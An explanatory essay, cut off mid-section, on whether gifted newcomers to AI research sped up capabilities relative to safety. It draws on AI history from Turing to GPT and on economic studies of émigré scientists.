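# Did highly intelligent newcomers speed up AI, and did their character and incentives matter more than their ability?

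## What is the dispute, and what would count as evidence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build machines that do tasks for which people use their minds. Exceptionally gifted people have entered the field since the 1950s, some to advance the technology and others because they feared it and wanted to make it safe. Observers disagree about what these people changed. Put simply, the question is whether AI would advance faster if a few hundred more such people entered the field, and whether the world would be safer or less safe.

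Employers face this question when they hire. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that minutes later he announced he would join OpenAI's safety division. The year before, he had co-written a paper on ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. He thinks he can best work on the problem inside a laboratory that builds the systems, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026). Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Top AI companies and trading firms also compete for a small pool of mathematics graduates much younger than Tsimerman. *월가·실리콘밸리 '수학천재' 영입전…신입 연봉 100만달러 시대* (Kim, 2026), a Korean summary of a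 Wall Street Journal report, puts the usual starting package at these firms at $350,000 to $500,000.

The question is sharper for people who recruit for AI safety, because the laboratories that employ safety researchers also build the systems that worry them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advises that a job at one of these companies may be the most useful thing some of its readers can do, and that some of the same jobs may be extremely harmful. One adviser in the charity's *Anonymous advice* thinks junior staff probably do more good by gaining skills than harm by advancing the technology. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the same choice, argues instead that most safety work inside the laboratories "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever larger systems.

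The question also comes up in the debate over human intelligence amplification (HIA), meaning any method of making living or future people substantially more intelligent. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay in favour of HIA, considers the worry that adding very intelligent people would add to the number building dangerous AI, and concludes that HIA would on balance lower the danger. Critics expect the extra ability to go mostly into building AI.

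### Terms

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do what people want. Safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable and harmless. It includes alignment, which is work on giving systems the intended goals.

Pace is how fast AI capabilities improve. Researchers measure it mainly with benchmark indices, which combine scores on many tests into one scale, and with algorithmic efficiency, which tracks how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new system matches last year's with half the computation, methods have improved even though nobody has built a more capable system.

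Cognitive ability means general skill at mental tasks. IQ and similar tests are used to score it, but the scores are an imperfect measure of intelligence. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 145 is three standard deviations above average. About one person in 740 scores that high.

A disposition is a lasting trait other than ability, such as persistence, ambition, caution or willingness to dissent. An incentive is an external reward or penalty, such as pay, status, or the prospect of losing to a rival company. A cautious researcher who moves from a university to a company racing its rivals faces new incentives immediately but keeps mostly the same disposition. Observers can easily confuse the two, because a cautious person under strong pressure to be quick may act much like a reckless one.

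### Three claims

Arguments about gifted newcomers tend to run three claims together:

- Newcomers raised the absolute pace, so AI reached a given level sooner than it would have without them.
- Newcomers raised capabilities more than they raised safety.
- Disposition, incentives and institutions, more than ability, decided which of the two a newcomer raised.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose that without the newcomers, engineers would build a dangerously powerful system in 2036 and researchers would learn how to control such systems in 2038, leaving the world exposed for two years. If the newcomers move those dates to 2034 and 2035, the dangerous system arrives two years sooner, but the period of exposure shrinks to one year. If they bring forward only the dangerous system, and the control method still arrives in 2038, the exposure lasts four years. Evidence that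 gifted people sped up AI is therefore not enough to show that they made it more dangerous.

The example leaves out the time that legislatures, courts and employers need to adapt. Faster AI gives them less of it even when safety research keeps up. People who put great weight on this will care about the absolute pace itself, while those who think the outcome depends entirely on solving the technical problem of control will care mostly about the difference between the two dates.

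The three claims also need different evidence. For absolute pace, the useful comparison is between a field that gained or lost able people and a similar field that didn't. For the balance between capabilities and safety, we have to estimate the same group's effect on both, including cases where safety work made systems more useful and so easier to sell. For disposition and incentives, we have to compare people of similar ability who differed in temperament or in what their employers rewarded. A story about a brilliant and reckless founder shows that the two traits can occur together, but we can't separate their effects without comparing that founder with an equally brilliant and cautious one.

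### The counterfactual problem

All three claims are about how the actual world differs from one nobody can observe. A person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that person had not entered the field.

If a researcher makes a discovery in 2017 that others would have made in 2019, the researcher advances the field by two years. A large industry may rest on that discovery by 2026, but the researcher isn't responsible for all of it, because without them the industry of 2026 would look roughly like the actual industry of 2024.

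Even two years may overstate the gain. If the discovery is useless until better computers arrive in 2020, both histories reach the useful system in the same year, and the head start gains nothing. Estimates of the role of compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them or test research ideas, are therefore relevant to the dispute. The gain could also exceed two years if an early success draws in money and people that would otherwise have stayed away.

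It is hard to know how long others would have taken to make the same advances. Some evidence comes from multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same thing, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such cases to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He did not conclude that geniuses are dispensable, because he thought it would take a considerable number of others, of varying talent, to eventually rediscover what one genius found. He also noted that historians usually know who made a discovery but seldom know how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists, of what competence, it takes to make a solution likely within a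 given time.

New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers later attempts to measure how common multiple discovery is. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 used a confidential database where biologists deposit their models before publication, so it included completed work that was not yet published. It found independent discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins.

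These low numbers imply long waits. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 67 percent (0.98^20). At 3 percent a year, it is 54 percent. Without its author, then, an ordinary paper's idea might have gone unpublished for decades.

Important problems draw more people. In the protein data, the most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being found each year (an illustrative figure that nobody has measured), the chance that nobody finds it for 20 years falls to 12 percent. With a constant yearly chance, the average wait is one divided by that chance, so it is 40 years at 2.5 percent, 10 years at 10 percent, and two years at 50 percent. The two-year gap in the example above is therefore typical of a very crowded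 field, where everyone can see that the problem matters.

New Things Under the Sun concludes that ideas are most fragile when their importance is clear only in hindsight. A gifted person may bring the answer to an obvious problem forward by months if hundreds of others are already working on it, but may bring the answer to a neglected problem forward by decades. So if safety research has fewer people per problem than capabilities research, a newcomer of given ability advances safety more. But whether extra ability helps solve safety problems in the same way is disputed.

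Selection is another obstacle, because able people join fields that are already rising, so their arrival and the field's progress will go together even if they contribute nothing. For example, *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that when Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI, he said he did not expect the mathematical profession to continue in its present form. Advances in AI helped to bring him into AI research, so a chart of talent against progress would show the two rising together whatever he went on to do. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from events that add or remove researchers for reasons unrelated to a field's prospects, such as a sudden death or the collapse of a state.

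Displacement reduces the effect of people who do contribute. It occurs when a newcomer takes a post, a grant or a share of compute that someone else would have had. If a laboratory has 50 posts and would fill them all anyway, the newcomer's effect on that laboratory is the difference between their work and that of the weakest person it would otherwise have employed. The effect on the world also includes whatever that person does instead, perhaps at a trading firm or a rival laboratory. The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists a case to study. According to New Things Under the Sun's account of work by Borjas and Doran, it had large effects on the job market for mathematicians in America, but the total number of papers changed little.

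How many people newcomers displace depends on what is scarce. If a laboratory would hire anyone above a certain standard and has the compute to keep them busy, a newcomer there displaces nobody. In a university department with one opening a year, almost every newcomer hired displaces someone else.

### Measuring ability

Weighing disposition against ability requires a measure of ability, but IQ scores for named researchers are almost never known. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) mentions a 1926 study by the psychologist Catharine Cox, who estimated IQs for 300 eminent figures. Such estimates rely on biography, so great achievement raises the estimate, and the score can't then explain the achievement. Agarwal and Gaule also cite a reported average IQ of around 140 for physicists with doctorates, but an average doesn't show any particular physicist's score.

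Researchers therefore use olympiad results, prizes and citations as proxies. Prizes and citations are weaker proxies because they record success, which also depends on persistence, luck and a good employer. Olympiad results are better because they come early. 量子位 reports that Tsimerman won gold medals for Canada at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2003 and 2004, with a perfect score in 2004.

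Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people whose last olympiad fell between 1981 and 2000. Higher scorers were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, published more and were cited more. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics. This is strong evidence that olympiad scores measure something that matters for research, though the economists leave open whether it is innate ability or practice. Unlike research problems, contest problems have known solutions, which contestants must find in a few hours without books or colleagues. The contest also doesn't test skill at choosing which problem to work on, which researchers call research taste.

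The same study also shows how to test for factors other than ability. Among participants with equal scores, those from low-income countries went on to produce 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and receive 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Circumstances therefore made a large difference even between people of equal measured talent. However, the study measured mathematical output, and nobody has a comparable data set on people's effects on AI safety.

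Studying only highly able people can make disposition look more important than ability. Suppose ability correlates at 0.5 with research success across the whole population, and so accounts for 25 percent of the variation in it. Among the most able one percent, roughly the people a leading laboratory might consider, ability scores spread about 31 percent as widely as in the whole population, and the correlation drops to about 0.18, or 3 percent of the variation. Ability still matters as much as before, but these people differ less in it, so whatever they still differ in, such as ambition or caution, will seem to explain nearly everything. Even if temperament predicts what the staff of one laboratory do, ability may still have decided who was hired.

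## What did gifted newcomers change in AI between 1950 and 2020?

The history of AI shows how close other people were to each major advance, and so roughly how long the field would otherwise have waited for it. A few individuals may have made the difference, or faster chips and more data may have meant that somebody else would soon have made the same discoveries. Any estimate in years is a judgement based on dates and near misses.

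### The founders

In 1950 Alan Turing, a mathematician at Manchester, proposed a test for machine intelligence and suggested building a simple program that could learn as a child does. In 1955 two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, joined Claude Shannon of Bell Labs and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM in proposing a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence", McCarthy's term. They held it at Dartmouth College in 1956.

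Several other people were already at work. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) describes two earlier starting points, Norbert Wiener's cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines) and a 1943 model of the neuron as a switch. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a program that proved theorems in logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a draughts program that improved with practice. Computers that could store a program had existed only since 1948, so the field could hardly have begun much sooner. If any one of the founders had been missing, it would probably have started a year or two later at most.

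The founders had a longer influence on the direction of research. McCarthy and Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate statements using explicit rules, and they led the laboratories at Stanford and MIT that trained many of the next generation of researchers. *A brief history of AI* (2021) reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, put enormous sums into AI projects during the 1960s. If Wiener's followers had received more of that money, more of the field might have worked on artificial neurons from the start. Whether this would have sped up AI depends partly on what a second group of newcomers could have done with the computers of the time.

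### *Perceptrons* and the lost decade

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt created the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A training rule adjusts the weights after each mistake, so the machine learns from examples instead of hand-written rules. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an estimate that perhaps a hundred groups were soon experimenting with it.

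Minsky had built a machine of simulated neurons as a student. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert, another mathematician at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can't learn. Most histories repeat one example, "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the sum is 0 when both inputs are 0, so t must be at least 0 to keep the output at 0. When only one input is 1, the sum is w₁ or w₂, so each of these must exceed t for the output to be 1. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A network with a second layer of neurons can solve the problem, but in 1969 there was no widely known way to train one.

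Historians disagree about how much damage the book did. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* says neural networks lost nearly a decade of funding because of it. *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023) says only that the book and its authors' standing temporarily stalled such work in the United States. Papert later conceded that nearly half of the book's findings supported the perceptron, and Minsky said the book might have been "overkill".

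In the 1988 edition, they defended themselves by arguing that perceptron work had already slowed by 1969 for lack of new results, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. *A brief history of AI* lists the limits of perceptrons as only one of three causes of the funding cuts, alongside inflated promises that researchers had failed to keep. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the story of a decisive refutation grew out of the need to justify symbolic AI's hold on money and authority, and that researchers rewrote it once neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, likens the standard version to a fairy tale, though he admits he is not neutral.

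The best evidence for a real delay is how long the missing training method, backpropagation, took to spread. It works out how much each weight in a layered network contributed to an error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. A larger and more confident field might well have adopted it in the 1970s.

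It is less clear that useful systems would have followed. One commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay about the episode, argues that neural networks 20 years earlier would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. A rough calculation supports this. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs spent three days training a small network on a workstation to read handwritten digits. If computer speed doubled every two years, the same run would have taken about three months in 1979, and researchers usually need many runs to get one that works.

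So Minsky and Papert may have set neural network research back by up to ten years, but they probably delayed useful systems by no more than a few. Even the shorter delay would mean that two very able people slowed AI, at least in the approach that later succeeded, by arguing persuasively about a real mathematical limit.

### Years of neglect, then AlexNet

Hinton came to neural networks from psychology, LeCun from engineering, and Yoshua Bengio from computer science in Montreal. They kept working on them through the 1990s and 2000s, when most machine learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to analyse and did as well on the small data sets of the time. Wojciech Zaremba, later a co-founder of OpenAI, looked for a doctoral programme in 2012. He told Ward, in *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, that only Toronto, Montreal and New York University were then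 working on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. His list omits Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, but the field was small.

The field of neural networks stopped being small after September 2012. Two of Hinton's students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, entered a network in a contest to identify objects in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's team had assembled. Krizhevsky programmed the network on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards, which were made for video games but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. He then spent a year adjusting and retraining it, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*. Hinton later said that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, and he himself "got the Nobel Prize".

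The network, AlexNet, failed to put the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of images. The runner-up failed for 26.2 percent. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had failed for about 28 percent and 25.8 percent, so the older methods had nearly stalled. Even if they had kept improving at the 2010–2011 rate, they would have needed more than four years to match AlexNet.

AlexNet's real rivals were other neural networks. Hinton's students had trained networks on graphics cards before AlexNet, according to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*. Dan Cireșan and others in Schmidhuber's group had also used graphics cards to train a similar network, which won a 2011 contest in reading traffic signs. With a public contest and data set, someone else would probably have matched AlexNet within a year or two.

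The effect of persisting through the years of neglect is harder to estimate. Nvidia didn't make its graphics cards easy to program for general purposes until 2007, and Li's team presented ImageNet in 2009, so twenty years of persistence couldn't have produced AlexNet much before 2010. Persistence did give the field a group of people ready to use the cards and images when they arrived. If Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all given up in the 1990s, others would have had to rebuild that expertise. Hinton's own revival of deep networks began with papers in 2006 and took six years to reach AlexNet. A delay of two to six years therefore seems plausible, and losing any one of the three would have caused a much shorter delay.

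### The transformer

AlexNet handled images, but language was harder. The usual networks for text, called recurrent networks, processed one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. They tended to lose information over long passages, and working one word at a time made poor use of graphics cards, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once.

In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in Bengio's laboratory, published a partial remedy with Bengio and Kyunghyun Cho. While translating, their network could look back at every word of the original and weight each by its relevance to the next word of the translation, a mechanism called attention. Groups at DeepMind and Facebook published related mechanisms within two months, so attention was a near-simultaneous discovery. Schmidhuber says the idea first appeared in a 1992 paper of his, as Turing Post's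 *Who came up with the term "attention"?* reports. If he is right, it lay mostly unused for over 20 years, until computers were powerful enough to use it.

At Google, Jakob Uszkoreit began to think that attention could replace recurrence altogether. In self-attention, the network compares each word in a passage with all the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and represents the word as a weighted mixture of the words in the passage. A recurrent network needs 1,000 sequential steps to read 1,000 words, while a layer of self-attention can process them all at once.

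Uszkoreit and some colleagues published a paper on self-attention in 2016. His collaborators then moved on to using it in Google's products, and he recruited a new team. By early 2017 the team's system matched the best recurrent networks at translation but had stopped improving. Then Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined it, and rewrote the code his own way, after which the system did much better than the recurrent networks.

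The resulting paper, *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, listed its eight authors in random order as equal contributors. According to Marche, in *Was Linguistic AI Created by Accident*, one of them, a 20-year-old intern named Aidan Gomez, thought of the work as "just machine translation", while Ashish Vaswani told him it was bigger. The gain in translation was modest. An early abstract reported an English-to-German score of 27.5 on BLEU, which measures out of 100 how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. That was just over one point above the best previous system, and the final paper raised it to 28.4. More importantly, their network, the transformer, took much less time to train, so others could build far larger ones.

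We can't estimate precisely how long the transformer would have taken without these eight people. It arrived two years and nine months after Bahdanau's paper. If the chance of finding it was the same every year, the best estimate of the average wait is also two years and nine months. But one event is very weak evidence, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average wait runs from nine months to more than a century.

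Near misses by other researchers narrow this range. A month before the transformer paper, a group at Facebook published a translation system that also dropped recurrence to make better use of graphics cards, but replaced it with a different method. Bahdanau, already an expert, came close but missed the step. He wrote that he "did not have the foresight" to see attention as the core of a network, yet when he read the Google paper he immediately told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead. Because the number of researchers was growing quickly, a reasonable guess is that others would have found the transformer one to three years later. Uszkoreit and Shazeer seem to have been the hardest of the eight to replace, because Uszkoreit pressed an idea that his collaborators had left and Shazeer made it work.

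### Physicists and scaling laws

By 2019, transformers with more parameters (adjustable weights) were clearly better at predicting text, but nobody had a good formula for how much better. A group at OpenAI published one in January 2020. Jared Kaplan, who led the research with Sam McCandlish, had spent the first 15 years of his career as an academic theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. McCandlish also had a doctorate in theoretical physics, and Dario Amodei, who guided the project, had one in biophysics.

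Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. They found that it followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, provided the model has enough data and training time. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it would take roughly a million times the compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless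 of most details of its molecules.

A group at the Chinese company Baidu had done much of the same work two years before OpenAI, which suggests that AI did not need physicists to look at it this way. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of graphics-processor time to test translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. Better network designs shifted the curve but did not make it steeper. They cited a 2016 speech-recognition paper as an earlier case of the same pattern. Its first author was Amodei, who was then at Baidu and later contributed to the OpenAI result.

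*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* came closer still in September 2019, predicting error from model size and data size together. Kaplan and colleagues noted in their paper that similar predictions for both had appeared after they finished their work. They added compute and a rule for allocating it. With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times larger and be trained on about twice the data.

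The rule turned out to be wrong. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each a little more than tripling when compute increases tenfold. By then several laboratories had trained models that were too large for their data. The physicists may therefore have sped up the decision to build big models while causing laboratories to waste some of the compute used to train them.

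There is now also a theoretical reason to think that any competent group would have measured the same scaling exponent, at least for data, because it comes from language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two words fades as they get further apart, and how quickly the next word becomes less uncertain as a reader sees more of what came before. The prediction had no free parameters and matched experiments on two quite different collections of text.

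The measurements in the OpenAI work saved a few months, perhaps a year. The work may have mattered more as a reason to spend money. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. A year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, an elevenfold increase. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. At that rate of growth, a model that size was due in early 2021, so OpenAI was about nine months ahead of the trend. Its lead was at least that long if rivals would have baulked at the cost without equations to justify it.

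### Alec Radford and GPT

Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, is the clearest case of an outsider without credentials. Pressman (2023), in *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot*, reports that Radford entered Olin, an engineering college near Boston with about 400 students, in 2011. He and his friend Slater Victoroff entered online prediction contests at night. AlexNet convinced Radford that deep learning had reached a critical point. The two started a company, Indico, in their dormitory and dropped out to run it. AlexNet thus also affected the pace of AI through the newcomers it attracted. This effect is easy to leave out when estimating how soon someone else would have built a similar network.

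At Indico, Radford and Luke Metz developed a network that could generate realistic images. In April 2016 the head of Nvidia demonstrated it on stage and credited LeCun's laboratory, which dismayed the people at Indico. Radford left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Victoroff says the slight was a big part of the reason, but Graham Brooks, an Indico investor, says the reason was money, because Radford's research was going to need billions of dollars for training.

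OpenAI was struggling in 2017, according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser, while Radford and a small team trained a language model on Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the text, yet one of the model's artificial neurons came to track whether a review was favourable. Soon after the transformer paper appeared, Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that Radford try the new design. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said they were "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted".

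The result, in June 2018, was GPT, a "generatively pretrained transformer". A pretrained model first learns to predict ordinary text, then trains on a particular task. Radford's team pretrained GPT on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, and then refined it on material such as questions and answers from the website Quora (Levy, 2023, *What OpenAI Really Wants*).

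Other researchers had already developed most of the components of GPT. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) traces generative pre-training back through a long line of academic work. Researchers at Google had pre-trained recurrent language models in 2015. Two other groups published successful pre-training methods in January and February 2018, though without transformers, and Google released BERT, a pre-trained transformer, that October. BERT's creators knew of GPT and compared their model with it, so the four-month gap between the two models understates Radford's lead. Without him, pre-trained transformers would probably have arrived within a year.

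The choice to keep enlarging a model that generates text was less common. BERT fills in missing words, which is useful for search but not for writing, and Google concentrated on uses like search. Radford went on to lead GPT-2, and he worked on both the software and the data for Kaplan's scaling laws. He may have sped up the development of generative models by one to three years, but his effect can't be separated from OpenAI's willingness to let him pursue them and to pay for the computers. Lynn Andrea Stein, who taught at Olin, described the students as smart and determined and called luck "a huge piece of it too".

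### Individuals, or chips and data?

The dates after 2010 support the view that others would soon have made these discoveries. For each advance, at least one other group was probably within about three years of making it, and often within one. Before 2010, good ideas could go unused for far longer, as backpropagation did for 12 years after Werbos's thesis. That also fits the hardware explanation, because few people are drawn to an idea when no available computer can show how well it works.

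Chips and data don't fully explain the pace of discovery, though, because the breakthroughs came years after their ingredients existed. AlexNet came three years after ImageNet, the transformer nearly three years after attention, and GPT-3 three years after the transformer. Some of that time went on unavoidable engineering, but quicker or bolder people could have shortened the rest. Google is the best example. It had the transformer, the chips, the data and most of the transformer paper's eight authors. Shazeer proposed replacing its entire search index with one huge transformer, an idea that even his co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought ridiculous at the time. Uszkoreit has since said that Google could realistically have had GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. If he is right, Google had enough talent and hardware but lacked the will to make a large and uncertain bet.

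The two explanations also overlap, since people make the data and the chips. Li began ImageNet when most of her colleagues were working on better algorithms for small sets of images. If the data made AlexNet due, Li deserves part of the credit.

The years saved in each case also cannot be added together. If the transformer had come two years later, faster chips might have meant that GPT-3 was delayed by only one year, whereas the time AlexNet saved grew when it drew Radford into the field.

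Finally, lists of cases like these make the average gifted newcomer look more valuable than they were, because historians compile them from successes. Douglas Lenat, one of the most admired AI researchers of his generation, began a project called Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write it down as explicit rules. He worked on it until his death in 2023, but it has had very little influence on today's leading systems.

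## What happens in other sciences when brilliant researchers arrive or leave?

The history of AI supports only rough guesses about how much later its breakthroughs would have come without the newcomers. The evidence is firmer in other sciences, where dictatorships, wars and early deaths moved or removed researchers. Economists usually study such events using difference-in-differences. They measure how much output changed in the fields that gained or lost people, then subtract the change in similar fields that did not. The result estimates the effect of the arrivals or departures, provided that output in both groups of fields would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

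### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants of Jewish descent, including university staff. By 1941, 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria had lost their posts, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measured how American inventors' output changed after these chemists arrived.

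The three economists compared 60 classes of technology in which émigrés held at least one US patent with 106 in which only other academic chemists from Germany or Austria did. They counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own. The average number of patents per class each year rose from 149 before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, and from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. The émigré classes gained about 108 more patents per class a year than the others. Adjusting for other influences, such as the age of each technology, cut this difference to 75, or 31 percent of the comparison classes' average.

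To check whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to boom, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would work. The chemists were unlikely to have chosen those fields for their future prospects in America. The estimate rose to 71 percent, perhaps because prejudice had kept émigrés out of the most promising American work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

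Inventors who were already working in the émigrés' fields did not patent more after 1933, and may have patented slightly less. The gain came from people new to those fields. Each patent class in which émigrés worked attracted 58 extra inventors a year, about three quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré followed the same pattern, with 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, 83 percent of them purely in émigré fields. Many would have become inventors anyway, but probably not in those fields.

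The weak point is the assumption that patenting in the émigré classes and the other classes would otherwise have followed parallel paths. The émigré classes were on average four years younger, and young technologies may grow faster. When Moser and colleagues accounted for each class's earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant, though taken together they still differed from zero. The effect also peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, which leaves plenty of time for other causes. At least 34 younger chemists also fled to the United States, and these younger émigrés patented in the same fields as the 26 professors, so the whole 31 percent can't be attributed to the professors.

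### Soviet mathematicians in America

American mathematicians fared much worse when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compiled the publication records of 29,392 Americans and 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, 336 of whom moved to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, those 336 published 27 papers each on average, against 7 for the Americans, and received five times as many citations.

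Decades of isolation had given the two countries different specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. American experts on integral equations therefore gained many new rivals and sources of ideas, while statisticians gained few. Borjas and Doran scored each American on how closely their earlier work matched the Soviet pattern, then compared high and low scorers before and after 1992.

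An American mathematician whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly went on to publish about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose work was unrelated to it, a large loss when the American average was 6.8. Among the quarter whose work overlapped most, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by nearly a fifth. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this loss but did not gain. Younger mathematicians fared worst. If their department hired an émigré, they were about ten percentage points more likely to move to another institution, usually a weaker one.

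The number of jobs barely changed. In the mathematics departments that trained doctoral students, the number of full-time staff with doctorates rose only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 in 1994–95, and in the 82 leading departments it fell. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help American departments absorb the Soviet mathematicians, but all of them refused.

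Borjas and Doran concluded that the newcomers' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote, without greatly enlarging the total. The evidence is fairly good for the 1990s, when the total was 9,245 papers a year, including 371 by émigrés, compared with 9,482 predicted from the Americans' earlier records. Over the longer period to 2008, however, the total was 284 papers a year above the prediction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 40 below to 610 above. The émigrés wrote 433 papers a year in that period. If they had displaced no American papers, the total would have been 433 above the prediction, and if they had displaced one for each of their own, it would have equaled the prediction. The interval includes both possibilities, though the estimate is closer to the first.

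These totals also leave out everyone who first published after 1989, and in chemistry the gain came from new entrants. Borjas and Doran did look at students separately. The émigrés' students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but the far more numerous students of Americans in Soviet-style fields published fewer. By a rough calculation, the losses outweighed the gains.

Counting papers can also miss benefits, because the solution to a long-standing problem adds one paper to the total, however valuable it is. Persi Diaconis, then a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

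### Departments that lost scientists or buildings

The Nazi dismissals also damaged the universities that the scientists left, and a few years later Allied bombs destroyed buildings at some of the same universities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used both events to compare how much scientists and facilities contributed to a department's output. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others.

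Borjas and Doran cite two earlier papers in which Waldinger found that the same dismissals harmed doctoral students who lost eminent supervisors, but did not make the remaining professors less productive. Moser and colleagues, who include Waldinger, explain that departments declined because they hired weaker people afterwards. So in both Germany and America, eminent scientists mattered largely because of who came to work near them, and much less because they improved their existing colleagues.

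Many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad, so the world lost less than their departments did. German universities also had to find replacements in a country that had driven out many of the best candidates. The four-to-one ratio between people and facilities comes from a time when a laboratory was cheap to rebuild. It might be very different in a science that depends on particle accelerators or, like AI, on computing power.

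### When a star dies

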